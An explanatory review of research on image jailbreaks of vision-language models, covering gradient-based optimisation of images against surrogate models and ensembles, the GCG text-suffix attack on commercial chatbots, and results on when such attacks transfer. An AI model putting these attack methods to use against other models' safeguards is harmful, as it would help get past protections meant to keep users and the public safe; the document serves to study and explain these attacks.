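# Why image jailbreaks have rarely transferred between vision-language models: the large negative studies and the dispute over them

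## Image jailbreaks and why they were expected to transfer

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can ask it what a photograph shows or have it read a chart. Commercial examples in early 2024 included OpenAI's GPT-4V, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Pro. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests. An image jailbreak is an image optimised to make a VLM comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

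By 2023 researchers could make an image that jailbroke a vision-language model (VLM) if they could inspect the model's inner workings. Until mid-2024, most of the evidence from image classifiers, text-only language models and open VLMs suggested that the same image would also work on other models. It was therefore surprising when Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked more than 40 open models and saw almost no transfer. A second group reported the same for a different kind of VLM.

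### How a VLM is built

Most open VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network called the connector. Developers usually take the first two ready-made. For example, they might combine CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on images paired with captions, with Meta's Llama 2 or the open chatbot Vicuna. The vision encoder (also called the vision backbone) turns an image into a list of number vectors. The language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first converts each token into a vector. The encoder's vectors do not fit this format, so the connector converts them into a form the language model can read. The language model then writes its answer using both the image's vectors and those of the user's question.

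Many open VLMs share parts. LLaVA, BLIP-2 and LLaMA-Adapter V2, all common in this research, have versions with the same CLIP encoder. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) notes that images made to fool ordinary image classifiers can also fool the encoder inside a larger model, which then passes misleading vectors onward. It is therefore natural to think that an image that disturbs one VLM will disturb another with the same encoder.

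The connector is the part developers have to train from scratch. Some train it alone first, with the language model frozen, and then train the two together; others train both together from the start. Either way the language model changes, and training on harmless data can weaken the refusals it had learned. None of the open VLMs that Schaeffer and colleagues tabulated had undergone safety training as a complete VLM, so some of them answer a fair number of harmful requests without any attack.

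In early-fusion models, developers turn images into tokens and train one model from the start to handle those tokens like text, rather than using a connector to join a separate vision encoder to a finished language model.

### How an attacker optimises an image

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights can calculate how the model's output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The list of these sensitivities for all pixels is called the gradient.

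The attacker starts from an image, either random noise or an ordinary photograph, and from a set of harmful requests, each paired with a response that complies. They calculate how probable the model makes those responses when it receives the image together with each request. Then they adjust every pixel a little in the direction that raises the probability, and repeat. The model itself stays fixed; only the image changes. Schaeffer and colleagues minimise a quantity that amounts to

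L(image) = − Σ log p(response | request, image)

where p is the probability the model assigns to the compliant response, and the sum runs over all the request-response pairs. If the attacker uses several models at once, the sum runs over the models as well. A low value of L means that the model has become likely to comply.

Images suit this procedure because pixel values vary in fine steps and a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 of them to adjust. Attacks on classifiers usually limit how much each pixel can change so that a person will not notice. A user who uploads a jailbreak image to a chatbot does not need to hide the changes and can drop this limit.

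An attacker who cannot access a model's internals can optimise an image on open models, whose internals are available, and then try it on the intended model. The open models are called surrogates, and the intended model is called the target. If the image also jailbreaks the target, the attack has transferred. Attackers can optimise a single image against several surrogates at once, called an ensemble, in the hope that it will work on a model they have never examined.

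An image jailbreak is universal if it works across many different harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack is judged to have worked, under a stated rule of judging. Models comply with some harmful requests even without a jailbreak, and the baseline rate measures this as the attack success rate with no optimised image. If the baseline rate is 30%, an image with a 30% success rate has not made the attack more successful.

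### Why attackers need transfer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not release the weights of the VLMs named above, so outsiders can send these models images and questions and read the answers, but cannot compute gradients. Jain and colleagues list two ways around this. An attacker can query the closed model many times and use the replies to work out which changes to the image help, or optimise the image on open surrogate models and hope it also works on the closed one. The second method requires almost no queries to the target before the attack.

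Transfer and universality together make the threat considerably larger. Wallace and colleagues (2019) explained why in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, an early work on text attacks. One person can do the difficult optimisation and give the result to anyone else, who then needs neither skill nor access to the target's internals. If a universal image transferred to commercial VLMs, anyone could download it and attach it to a harmful question.

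### The precedent from image classifiers

The oldest reason to expect transfer came from classifiers, models that assign an input one label from a fixed list. Researchers had long known that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and that the altered image often fools other classifiers too. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured this on handwritten digits. They trained several neural networks on separate portions of the data, and at least 49 percent of the images altered to fool one network also fooled another. They then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how either worked. Using 800 queries to each service, they trained a simple substitute model, altered images to fool it, and sent those images to the two services. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19 percent of them and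 Google's 88.94 percent.

Some of their other figures were much lower. In a second experiment, they altered images to fool each of five types of model, including neural networks and decision trees, and then tested all the images on one neural network. It mislabelled between 0.82 and 38.27 percent of them, depending on the type of model the images had been made to fool. Such a wide range was normal. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), anywhere from a few percent to almost 100 percent of altered images can transfer, depending on the models, the data and other factors.

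In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested whether images optimised to fool one classifier also fooled another. They used five large classifiers and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. The altered images fooled the second classifier between 61 and 95 percent of the time when any wrong label counted as success, but only between 0 and 4 percent of the time when it had to give a particular wrong label chosen in advance.

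Attacking an ensemble of classifiers made the chosen wrong label transfer more often. Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image which fools several models at once is more likely to fool another. They optimised images against four of the five classifiers and tested them on the fifth, which gave the chosen label for between 11 and 46 percent of the images, depending on which classifier they had held out. They also tried the commercial service Clarifai.com, knowing nothing about its model or training data. They judged subjectively that its label was close to the chosen one for 18 percent of the images optimised against an ensemble, compared with 2 percent of those optimised against a single classifier.

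*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single small perturbation could make a classifier mislabel most natural images, and that such perturbations also generalised well to other networks.

A jailbreak resembles the harder of the two tasks in Liu and colleagues' experiments, because the target VLM has to produce a particular kind of answer, and gibberish would not help anyone do harm. On that comparison, the classifier results gave little reason to expect image jailbreaks to transfer from a single surrogate, but a fair amount of reason to expect transfer from an ensemble.

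### Text suffixes that worked on commercial chatbots

The result that most raised expectations of transfer was about text. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It searches for a string of tokens, mostly gibberish to people, that makes a language model begin its reply by agreeing when a user adds the string to the end of a harmful request. This search is harder than the one for images because tokens can't be changed gradually, as pixel values can. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacement tokens, then tests a sample of them and keeps the best.

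Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on 25 harmful requests with two sizes of Vicuna. One run also used two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then tried the suffixes on closed models with 388 other requests. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone (baseline rate) | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
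| One suffix, from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of several suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The bottom row favors the attack because it allows several tries at each request. Elsewhere in the paper, Zou and colleagues give slightly different figures, including 53.6 percent for GPT-4. The table shows that the attack worked on GPT-4 but had little effect on Claude 2, and the evidence for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, consists of examples without a measured success rate. People nonetheless often cite the work as having broken all three. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were so vulnerable because Vicuna, the surrogate, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs and so already resembled the target.

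Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, disputed how general the result was. Their title uses "universal" to mean that a suffix transfers to every model, not that it works across many requests. They took the three sets of surrogates that Zou and colleagues had used, optimised three suffixes on each set, and tested them on 13 open models. They reported how much each suffix raised the success rate above the baseline. They judged the answers with Llama-Guard, a model that labels responses harmful or harmless, whereas Zou and colleagues had matched set phrases.

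Some suffixes transferred to models such as Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B the average gain was zero, even though Meade and colleagues tested with the same requests they had used to optimise the suffixes. The developers of these three models trained them for safety with human or AI preference judgements, instead of only fine-tuning them on examples of good answers. Suffixes optimised on the smaller Llama 2 chat model also did not work on the larger one, or the reverse.

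The two papers are compatible. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4, and they pointed out that OpenAI might have patched its models in the meantime. They claimed only that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist. A later version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, describes the suffixes as "not consistently transferable". So the evidence in the spring of 2024 suggested that text jailbreaks sometimes transferred to commercial models, but that the models with the most thorough safety training tended to resist them. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later wrote in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that the success of text jailbreaks had inspired both 2024 studies of image jailbreaks.

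### Images that jailbreak open VLMs

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, were among the first to show that images can jailbreak VLMs. For nearly any trained neural network, someone can construct an input that produces a chosen behaviour, and they asked whether safety training had changed this. For text the answer was unclear, because the automatic search methods of the day could not reliably find such inputs. With optimised images, however, they made three open VLMs (MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter) produce toxic text. They concluded that alignment techniques that ignore optimised inputs were unlikely to remove the risk.

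Other groups soon obtained harmful outputs from open VLMs in similar ways, and by early 2024 few researchers doubted that an attacker with access to a model's weights could do this. Most of this work covered a handful of models and measured toxic language, which is a looser test than checking whether an answer would help someone do harm. It also provided little evidence about transfer. In their literature review, Schaeffer and colleagues could not find whether Carlini and colleagues' images worked on other models, and the groups that had tested transfer disagreed.

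## The 2024 study of more than 40 models: design and main result

Because the evidence on transfer was thin and contradictory, Schaeffer and colleagues (ICLR 2025) ran one consistent test on a large set of open VLMs. Every image jailbroke the models the researchers had optimised it against, but in the main experiments it had little or no effect on any other model.

They thought that some of the contradictions came from earlier groups' methods. Those groups had attacked few VLMs, often ones that contained the same older language models, and had used different datasets, limits on the image and definitions of success. Some had not reported a baseline rate. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used the same attack and scoring for every model.

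### The models

Most of the models belong to a suite called Prismatic. In *Prismatic VLMs*, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested which design choices make a VLM better at tasks such as answering questions about photographs. They first trained their own copy of LLaVA 1.5, a popular open VLM, and checked that it performed like the original. They then changed one thing at a time, such as the vision encoder, the language model, the image resizing method or the amount of training. They kept the random starting values and the order of the training examples fixed, so that differences between two models would come from the change they had made.

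The researchers released all the trained models on Hugging Face, and many of the models' names show how they differ. For example, one Llama 2 model was trained without the text-only conversations that the others received, and some versions of the LLaVA copy were trained on extra image data from one or both of two further datasets.

If an image fails to transfer between two unrelated VLMs, the cause could be the encoder, the language model, the training data or anything else that differs. The Prismatic family helps isolate the cause because researchers can compare models that share an encoder with models that do not, and do the same for each of the other parts. Schaeffer and colleagues also had practical reasons for choosing it. They could easily adapt the code to compute gradients for an image, which would have taken much more work with other VLMs. The training code was public, so they could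 add their own models. According to Karamcheti and colleagues, training a model with 7 billion parameters takes less than nine hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

Schaeffer and colleagues used this code to build 18 new VLMs. They wanted newer language models because much of the earlier research had used older ones without safety training, such as Vicuna. They combined each of six instruction-tuned models (Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3 Instruct, two sizes of Gemma Instruct, Mistral Instruct and Phi 3 Instruct) with three choices of vision encoder, which were CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP together with DINOv2. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images paired with captions, and DINOv2 was trained on images alone.

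The main experiments used 30 models: 28 from the Prismatic family, plus DeepSeek-VL and Qwen-VL. The table shows how many of the Prismatic models use each language model and vision encoder. The number after each name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Language model | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
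| Llama 2 13B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma Instruct 2B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma Instruct 7B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two Vicuna models are the copies of LLaVA 1.5. The Llama 2 models come in pairs because Karamcheti and colleagues trained one version of each with the same data and training budget as LLaVA 1.5, and another with more data and for longer. Four of the 18 new VLMs, including all three with Phi 3, are not among the 30. The total of more than 40 also includes a group of nearly identical models that Schaeffer and colleagues used in later experiments.

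Prismatic models that use the same type of vision encoder usually have identical encoder weights. Karamcheti and colleagues found that performance fell sharply if they let the encoder change during training, so they normally kept it frozen. An image should therefore produce the same vectors in every Prismatic model that uses CLIP, and only the connector and the language model then process those vectors differently. If image jailbreaks worked mainly by disturbing the encoder, they should have transferred easily among the 11 models with CLIP in the table.

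The models also had weak defences. The only safety examples in the Prismatic training data were in about 40,000 text conversations with ChatGPT, some of which included refusals. Karamcheti and colleagues found that these gave a VLM at least minimal safeguards, especially if its language model had none, but they described their testing as cursory. Meade and colleagues had found that text suffixes tended to fail on models with thorough safety training. Safety training does not explain the image results well, because many of the target VLMs had little of it and the images still did not transfer to them.

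The controlled family also limits how far the results extend. All the models in the table have 2 to 13 billion parameters and the same basic design. Karamcheti and colleagues left open whether their performance findings would hold for models with 70 billion parameters or more, or for VLMs that compress the image before passing it to the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues tested no commercial models. However, models that share so many parts ought to be easier to attack with one image than unrelated models, so the lack of transfer within this family is stronger evidence against transfer than the same result for 28 unrelated VLMs would have been.

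### Optimising the images

The researchers looked for the image that minimises

L(image) = − log ∏ₙ ∏ₘ pₘ(responseₙ | requestₙ, image)

where n runs over the request-response pairs, m runs over the models under attack, and pₘ is model m's probability for the response. This is the sum given earlier, written as the logarithm of a product (∏).

Because the loss is based on the product of the models' probabilities, the image has to work on every model in the attack. For example, if an image gives the target answer a probability of 0.5 on one model and 0.1 on a second, the joint probability is 0.05 and the loss is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. Raising the first model's probability to 1 would only reduce the loss to about 2.3, while raising the second's to 0.5 would reduce it to about 1.4. An image that worked perfectly on the first model but left the second at 0.001 would have a loss of about 6.9.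 The optimiser therefore gains most by improving the image on the model least likely to give the target answer.

An image also has a high loss if it makes the answer to one request certain but leaves the answers to the others very unlikely, so the procedure favours images that work on many requests.

Each image was 512 by 512 pixels, and each pixel value could change freely. Schaeffer and colleagues started some images from random noise and others from an ordinary photograph, and found that the starting point made no difference. They optimised every image for 50,000 steps, which turned out to be far more than the attack needed.

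The researchers used three datasets of requests and responses to see whether the choice of text affected transfer. They optimised the images on one part of each and kept the rest for testing.

| Dataset | Pairs for optimising | Pairs for testing | Target responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 416 | 104 | "Sure", followed by a restatement of the request |
| Anthropic HHH | 416 | 104 | Harmful answers adapted by hand from conversations in which people provoked a model |
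| Generated | 48,000 | 12,000 | Full answers written by Llama 3 Instruct |

Zou and colleagues had used AdvBench for their text suffixes, so the image attack had the same kind of target as a text attack known to transfer. AdvBench's responses are very repetitive, though, and an optimized image might make a model produce that one formula without making it more helpful to someone who wants to do harm. The second dataset, HHH ("helpful, honest, harmless"), has more varied answers but is just as small.

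The third dataset is more than a hundred times larger. The researchers listed 51 harmful topics, mostly illegal activities, and had Claude 3 Opus write 100 subtopics per topic and 20 requests per subtopic. Claude consistently refused to write the harmful answers, so they had Llama 3 Instruct write 20 for each request. Claude then picked the most harmful of these and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers kept only the pairs rated 5, discarding between 20 and 70 percent depending on the topic. They also deleted by hand any warnings they found in the remaining answers.

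Schaeffer and colleagues report that using the third dataset did not help images transfer, which suggests that the failure was not caused by fitting a few hundred similar sentences too closely. However, the charts of their main results show only the AdvBench runs.

### Scoring the answers

The researchers looked for answers that were both harmful and useful to the user, which they called "harmful-yet-helpful". This excluded refusals and nonsense. They planned four ways to measure an image's effect and kept two.

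The first was cross-entropy, the loss above calculated on requests held out for testing. It is quick to compute and needs no judge, but it only measures how likely the model is to give one particular answer, so it misses other answers that are just as harmful.

For the other three measures, Schaeffer and colleagues had each VLM write answers and had another AI model judge them, using LlamaGuard 2, the HarmBench classifier and Claude 3 Opus in turn. Based on their own reading of the answers, they often disagreed with the first two judges about whether an answer was harmful. They noted that other researchers had reported similar problems, so they dropped both and kept Claude.

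Following a written rubric, Claude first described how helpful and how harmful each answer was, then rated it from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and helpful). The harmful-yet-helpful score is the average of these ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 could come from many half-useful answers or from a mixture of refusals and fully useful ones, so it does not mean that the model complied with half the requests.

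Claude was the judge and had also selected the target answers in the generated dataset. An image optimised on that dataset pushes a model towards answers that Claude has already rated as very harmful. This could make the attack look more successful than it was, but it would not make a successful transfer look like a failure. Cross-entropy does not depend on Claude, and the researchers saw no transfer on either measure when they attacked groups of eight models.

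As a baseline, the researchers scored each VLM with the starting image and compared that score with the one for the finished image. In two of the later experiments, the scores without an attack were about 0.15 and 0.30.

### Attacks on a single model

In the first experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues attacked each of the 30 models separately, varying the starting image and the dataset. They then tested the resulting images on the other models in the set.

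The attack always worked on the model the image was optimised for, including on requests not used in the optimisation. It took fewer than 500 steps each time, under one percent of the full run. The number of steps was similar whether or not the language model's developers had trained it to follow instructions or to refuse harmful requests.

This suggests that the language model's safety training gave almost no protection against an attacker with access to the VLM's weights. The researchers partly attributed this to the further training that turns a language model into a VLM. They recommended that defences include a way to detect jailbreak images.

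None of the images transferred to another model. It made no difference whether the two VLMs had the same vision encoder or language model, whether the language models had received safety training, or which starting image and dataset were used.

The set included six pairs of VLMs that shared both the encoder and the language model. These are the Llama 2 models in the table, and one model in each pair was trained longer and on more data. The researchers reported no transfer to any other model, including within these pairs, although they later found partial transfer between models that were even more alike.

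Jailbreaks failed to transfer even between VLMs with shared parts. This is the most surprising part of the result, because shared parts were the main reason to expect transfer between open VLMs. Two VLMs with the same frozen encoder get the same vectors for an image, yet the image jailbreaks only one of them. An image jailbreak must therefore depend on how the connector and language model process those vectors.

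An attack could also transfer early in the optimisation and then stop transferring as the image adapts more closely to its surrogate. The researchers scored the other models throughout the 50,000 steps and found no period when the image worked on them.

The study could have missed an image that raised another model's attack success rate by a few percentage points. VLMs choose their words partly at random, and the researchers found that this alone could change success rates by about 10 points, even without an optimised image. They presented the main results as charts and set no numerical threshold for transfer. In one place they write that there was no transfer to any other model, and in another that there was "little-to-no" transfer. A rise of a few points would be of little use to an attacker, but it would matter to someone trying to understand whether the models share any weakness.

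The procedure would have detected a larger effect, since it did find transfer between nearly identical models. There is also evidence that Prismatic models can share weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues later optimised text suffixes on two Prismatic models at a time and found that some suffixes worked on up to 100 percent of requests on other models in the suite, though on some models they did not work at all. The lack of transfer therefore seems specific to the images.

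### Attacks on eight models at once

Attacking an ensemble of models had been the standard way to improve transfer, for both image classifiers and text suffixes. Schaeffer and colleagues formed three ensembles of eight VLMs from the same set of 30 and optimised a single image against each ensemble. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble on held-out requests, but it did not jailbreak any of the 22 models outside it. Optimising for much longer did not improve transfer.

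The researchers also found that jailbreaking eight models with one image took about as many steps as jailbreaking a single model, and the loss ended up at the same level, even though attacking eight at once might seem harder. They compared this with Stanislav Fort's 2023 work, which showed that a single change could push many different images towards many different labels at once.

An image might work so easily on eight models because they share a weakness that it exploits. If so, it should also work on most other models built in the same way, but it did not for any of the three ensembles.

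The other possibility is that the image contains a separate solution for each model. In a simplified example, each model multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, and the attack works on a model when its total reaches a certain level. An image with 786,432 pixel values can easily meet this condition for one model. If the models use different weights, it can meet the condition for eight models almost as easily, because the attacker can adjust a different combination of pixels for each one. Success on all eight is then no evidence that the image will work on a ninth model with different weights.

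Real VLMs are much more complicated than this, but the example explains why the ensembles may have failed. Adding models to an ensemble improves transfer if each one rules out some of the images that work only on particular models. The search should then become harder, and the remaining images should be more likely to exploit something the models share. The search did not become noticeably harder with eight models, which suggests that the added models ruled out very few of these images. The researchers conjectured that an image has too many values to adjust, compared with a short text suffix.

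The experiment leaves open how many models would be enough. If eight models barely restrict the image, nine or ten probably won't either, but a much larger number might, as might eight models that differed more from each other. Most of the 30 models were built with the same code and similar training data.

### What the researchers claimed

Schaeffer and colleagues described the result cautiously, writing that "we do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist" and that the work was meant to show that such attacks had been largely unsuccessful despite serious efforts. In the abstract, they suggest that VLMs "may be more robust" than language models and classifiers to gradient-based transfer attacks. The introduction is slightly less cautious and leaves out the "may".

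Both statements are about one type of attack. The researchers used a standard loss function and a standard optimiser on images that they could change without restriction. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, and they acknowledged that optimising the images differently might have led to significantly different findings.

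## Transfer between near-identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked for conditions under which image jailbreaks would transfer. They tested models that differed in only one detail of their training and found partial transfer for two kinds of difference, but none for a third. When they optimised one image against eight such models, it usually worked almost as well on a ninth.

The experiments used a base VLM and eight variants of it. The base model combines the CLIP encoder with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and was trained for one epoch, or one pass through the training data. The variants have the same encoder and language model, and their connectors started from the same random weights as the base model's. Three variants had extra training data, one had a different training recipe, and four were trained for longer.

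| Difference between the models | Surrogates | Targets | Harmful-yet-helpful score on the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Base model | Three models trained on the same data plus more | Rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
| Training recipe | Base model (one stage) | Two-stage version | No transfer |
| Length of training | Base model (1 epoch) | The same model after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs | Fell with further training, to about 40% at 3 epochs, against a baseline of about 30% |
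| Any one of these | One, two or eight of the nine models | A model outside the attacked set | Rose with the number of surrogates, to near the maximum with eight, but no transfer to the two-stage model |

The percentages are harmful-yet-helpful scores, rescaled from the judge's ratings of 1 to 5. If the rescaling was linear, the attacked base model's score of about 87.5% is an average rating of 4.5, and 15% is a rating of 1.6.

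### Extra training data

The base model was trained on LLaVA 1.5's instruction data. Two of the target models were also trained on one further dataset each, and the third on both. The researchers optimised an image on the base model, using the large generated set of requests and answers, and then tested it on the other three.

The scores on these three models rose by 25 to 45 points, well above the variation of about 10 points that the researchers saw from random sampling alone. The attacked model gained about 72 points, so between a third and three-fifths of the effect transferred. However, a score of 40% to 60% means an average rating between 2.6 and 3.4, so many of the answers were still refusals or of limited use.

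The cross-entropy on the three targets fell only slightly, even though the judge rated their answers as much more harmful. The image had made these models more willing to help with harmful requests, but not much more likely to give the particular answers in the dataset. Gupta and colleagues later found something similar with text suffixes, some of which jailbroke VLMs even though they made the dataset's answers less likely.

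This result seems to conflict with the main experiments, where jailbreaks did not transfer within the six pairs of VLMs that shared an encoder and a language model. The models in each of those pairs differed in both training data and training length, whereas here they differed only in training data. Transfer may have survived the difference in data alone but not both differences together. The comparison is loose because the pairs used Llama 2 instead of Vicuna and the published charts for them show a different set of requests.

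### One-stage and two-stage training

Some developers train the connector alone before training it with the language model (two-stage training), and others train both together from the start (one-stage training). Either way, the connector starts with random weights, so the vectors it passes to the language model are meaningless at first.

In two-stage training, the connector first learns to produce vectors that the unchanged language model can use. In one-stage training, the language model begins adapting to the connector while its output is still close to random. Karamcheti and colleagues had found that the two methods produce equally good models.

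Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image on the one-stage base model and tried it on the two-stage version. The image did not transfer, although both models had started with identical weights in every part.

To see why this might happen, let E be the vision encoder, C the connector and G the language model. The answer depends on

G(C(E(image)), request)

E is the same in both models, but C and G differ. A connector can change the form of its output without losing quality if the language model changes to match. Two models can therefore describe photographs equally well while using different vectors for the same photograph. An image jailbreak that depends on the exact vectors would then work on only one of them.

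In two-stage training, the connector already has trained weights when the language model starts to change. The researchers therefore regarded two-stage training as one-stage training with a different starting connector. The models in the other experiments had the same starting connector and showed some transfer, so the researchers concluded that the way visual information enters the language model plays a critical role in transfer.

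The inference is reasonable, but the experiment does not isolate the connector. The language models also differ after training, and the first stage adds training that the base model never had. The researchers also tested only one two-stage model. A more informative experiment would be to train several models that differ only in the connector's random starting weights, then measure transfer between them.

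### Further training of the same model

Schaeffer and colleagues were puzzled that jailbreak images still transferred somewhat when a model was trained on extra data, but not at all when the training recipe changed. They optimised an image on the base model after one epoch and tested it on copies of the same model saved later in training. The data stayed the same, so the models differed only in the number of training steps.

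The image worked best on the checkpoints at 1.25 and 1.5 epochs, less well at 2 epochs, and worst at 3 epochs. The researchers concluded that continued training changes a model's internal representations in a way that undermines transfer.

At 3 epochs the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. This 10-point gap is no larger than the fluctuation they reported from random sampling alone, so the image may have had no effect on the 3-epoch model. The comparison is approximate because they measured that fluctuation in attack success rates, not in this score. The evidence for a decline is stronger than the evidence that any transfer remained at 3 epochs, because the scores fell in the expected order.

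The baseline also differed between experiments, at about 15% in the one with extra data and about 30% here, and the researchers do not explain why. A score of 40% is therefore a gain of about 25 points in that experiment and about 10 in this one.

The decline suggests another explanation for the two-stage result. If two more epochs are enough to remove almost all transfer, the two-stage model might be further from the base model than the others are, and the connector might have no special role. The ensemble experiment offers some evidence on this.

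### Ensembles of near-identical models

The researchers then optimised images against one, two or eight of the nine models and tested each image on a model they had not attacked. For the attacks on eight, they used every model except the target. For the attacks on two, they used the models they considered closest to the target, such as the checkpoints at 1.5 and 2 epochs when the target was the checkpoint at 3 epochs.

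Transfer improved as the number of surrogates rose from one to two to eight. With eight, the image scored close to the maximum on every target except the two-stage model, where it had no effect. Eight surrogates were therefore enough when they closely resembled the target, unlike the eight more varied ones in the main experiments.

Some of the improvement from one surrogate to two may reflect a better choice of surrogate. The image that barely worked at 3 epochs came from the model at 1 epoch, whereas the pair at 1.5 and 2 epochs was closer to the target. The improvement from two to eight is better evidence that the number of surrogates matters, because most of the added models were less similar to the target than the original two.

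Many of the targets also fell between the eight surrogates in training. When the target was the checkpoint at 1.5 epochs, the surrogates included earlier and later checkpoints. When the target was trained on one extra dataset, the surrogates included a model trained on that dataset and another. An image that works on all the surrogates is likely to work on a model between them.

The 3-epoch and two-stage models both resisted the image from the base model. Using an ensemble of eight overcame the 3-epoch model's resistance but not the two-stage model's, which suggests that changing the recipe had an effect that more training steps did not. However, the ensemble for the 3-epoch model included three checkpoints from earlier in its training, and the ensemble for the two-stage model had no equivalent. Including a second two-stage model among the surrogates might have been enough for the attack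 to transfer.

A single image can jailbreak both one-stage and two-stage models. The two-stage model was one of the eight surrogates whenever the target was a one-stage model, and the researchers report that their images jailbroke every model they attacked. Such an image is difficult to find without access to a two-stage model.

### What "highly similar" means

Schaeffer and colleagues summarised these results by saying that image jailbreaks transfer only if the attacked models are "highly similar" to the target. They acknowledged that they had no mathematical definition of "highly similar" and listed making it precise as future research.

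In practice, the researchers called models "highly similar" if they shared an encoder, a language model and a starting connector, and differed in one detail of training. The two-stage model met this standard, and the researchers grouped it with the other eight, but it was the only one to which no image jailbreak transferred. A shared starting point and a small difference in training are therefore not enough for transfer.

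Excluding the two-stage model from the definition because images do not transfer to it would make the claim circular. To predict whether an image will transfer to a new model, a researcher needs a measure of similarity that does not depend on the outcome of the attack.

The number of extra training steps is one possible measure of how similar two models are. It fits the checkpoint experiment but does not work for models with different recipes, and the effect of a step probably depends on the data and on how far each step moves the weights. Another possible measure compares the vectors that two models compute for the same input. Gupta and colleagues did this for 13 versions of one small Llama 3 language model, fine-tuned (trained further) on three datasets. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when vectors point in the same direction, was above 0.9 for every pair of versions and below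 0.05 for independently developed models. Attacks on the vectors fed into one version consistently worked on the others. Gupta and colleagues called their similarity measures heuristic and did not show that a particular value is enough for transfer.

All the positive results of the 2024 study also come from a single combination of encoder and language model, so they do not show how much extra training a different VLM could undergo before transfer disappeared.

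### Fine-tuned copies of open models

An outsider will rarely have near-identical versions of a model that a company developed privately. However, many companies fine-tune an open model for tasks such as answering customers' questions. An attacker who knows which open model the company used can download it and optimise an image on it. The attacker does not have the company's training data or the finished model, so this resembles the checkpoint experiment more than the one with eight surrogates.

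Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, tested this case with Qwen2-VL, a family of open VLMs from Alibaba. They optimised images on the original models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then tried them on four fine-tuned copies of each. They fine-tuned each copy on about 4,000 examples of safe behaviour, updating different parts of the model each time. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for ordinary optimised images with no limit on pixel changes.

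| Parts updated in fine-tuning | 2B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the attacked model) | 94.8 | 98.8 |
| Language model | 52.2 | 43.1 |
| Language model and connector | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| Language model and vision encoder | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All three | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The images kept about half their effect when the vision encoder stayed frozen and lost all of it when the encoder changed. This makes sense if an image jailbreak depends on the precise vectors the encoder produces. The Prismatic experiments could not show this, because all nine models had the same encoder.

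Fine-tuning the connector as well as the language model made little difference to transfer. The connector in Qwen2-VL was already fully trained, so fine-tuning probably changed it only slightly. In the 2024 study, the one-stage and two-stage connectors were trained separately from random weights. This finding is compatible with the two-stage result if transfer depends on how much a connector changes.

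Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained a set opening phrase and no words typical of a refusal. This rule does not check whether the answer would help someone do harm, so their figures are not comparable with harmful-yet-helpful scores. The rule also misses harmful answers that begin differently.

They also fine-tuned a copy of the 7B model on about 205,000 ordinary examples, updating only the language model. Without any attack, this copy failed to refuse 45.4 percent of harmful requests, compared with 0.4 percent for the original. With the unlimited image, it failed to refuse 75.8 percent but gave the set opening for only 13.7 percent. Counting every answer without a refusal as a transferred jailbreak would therefore credit the image with much of the effect of the fine-tuning.

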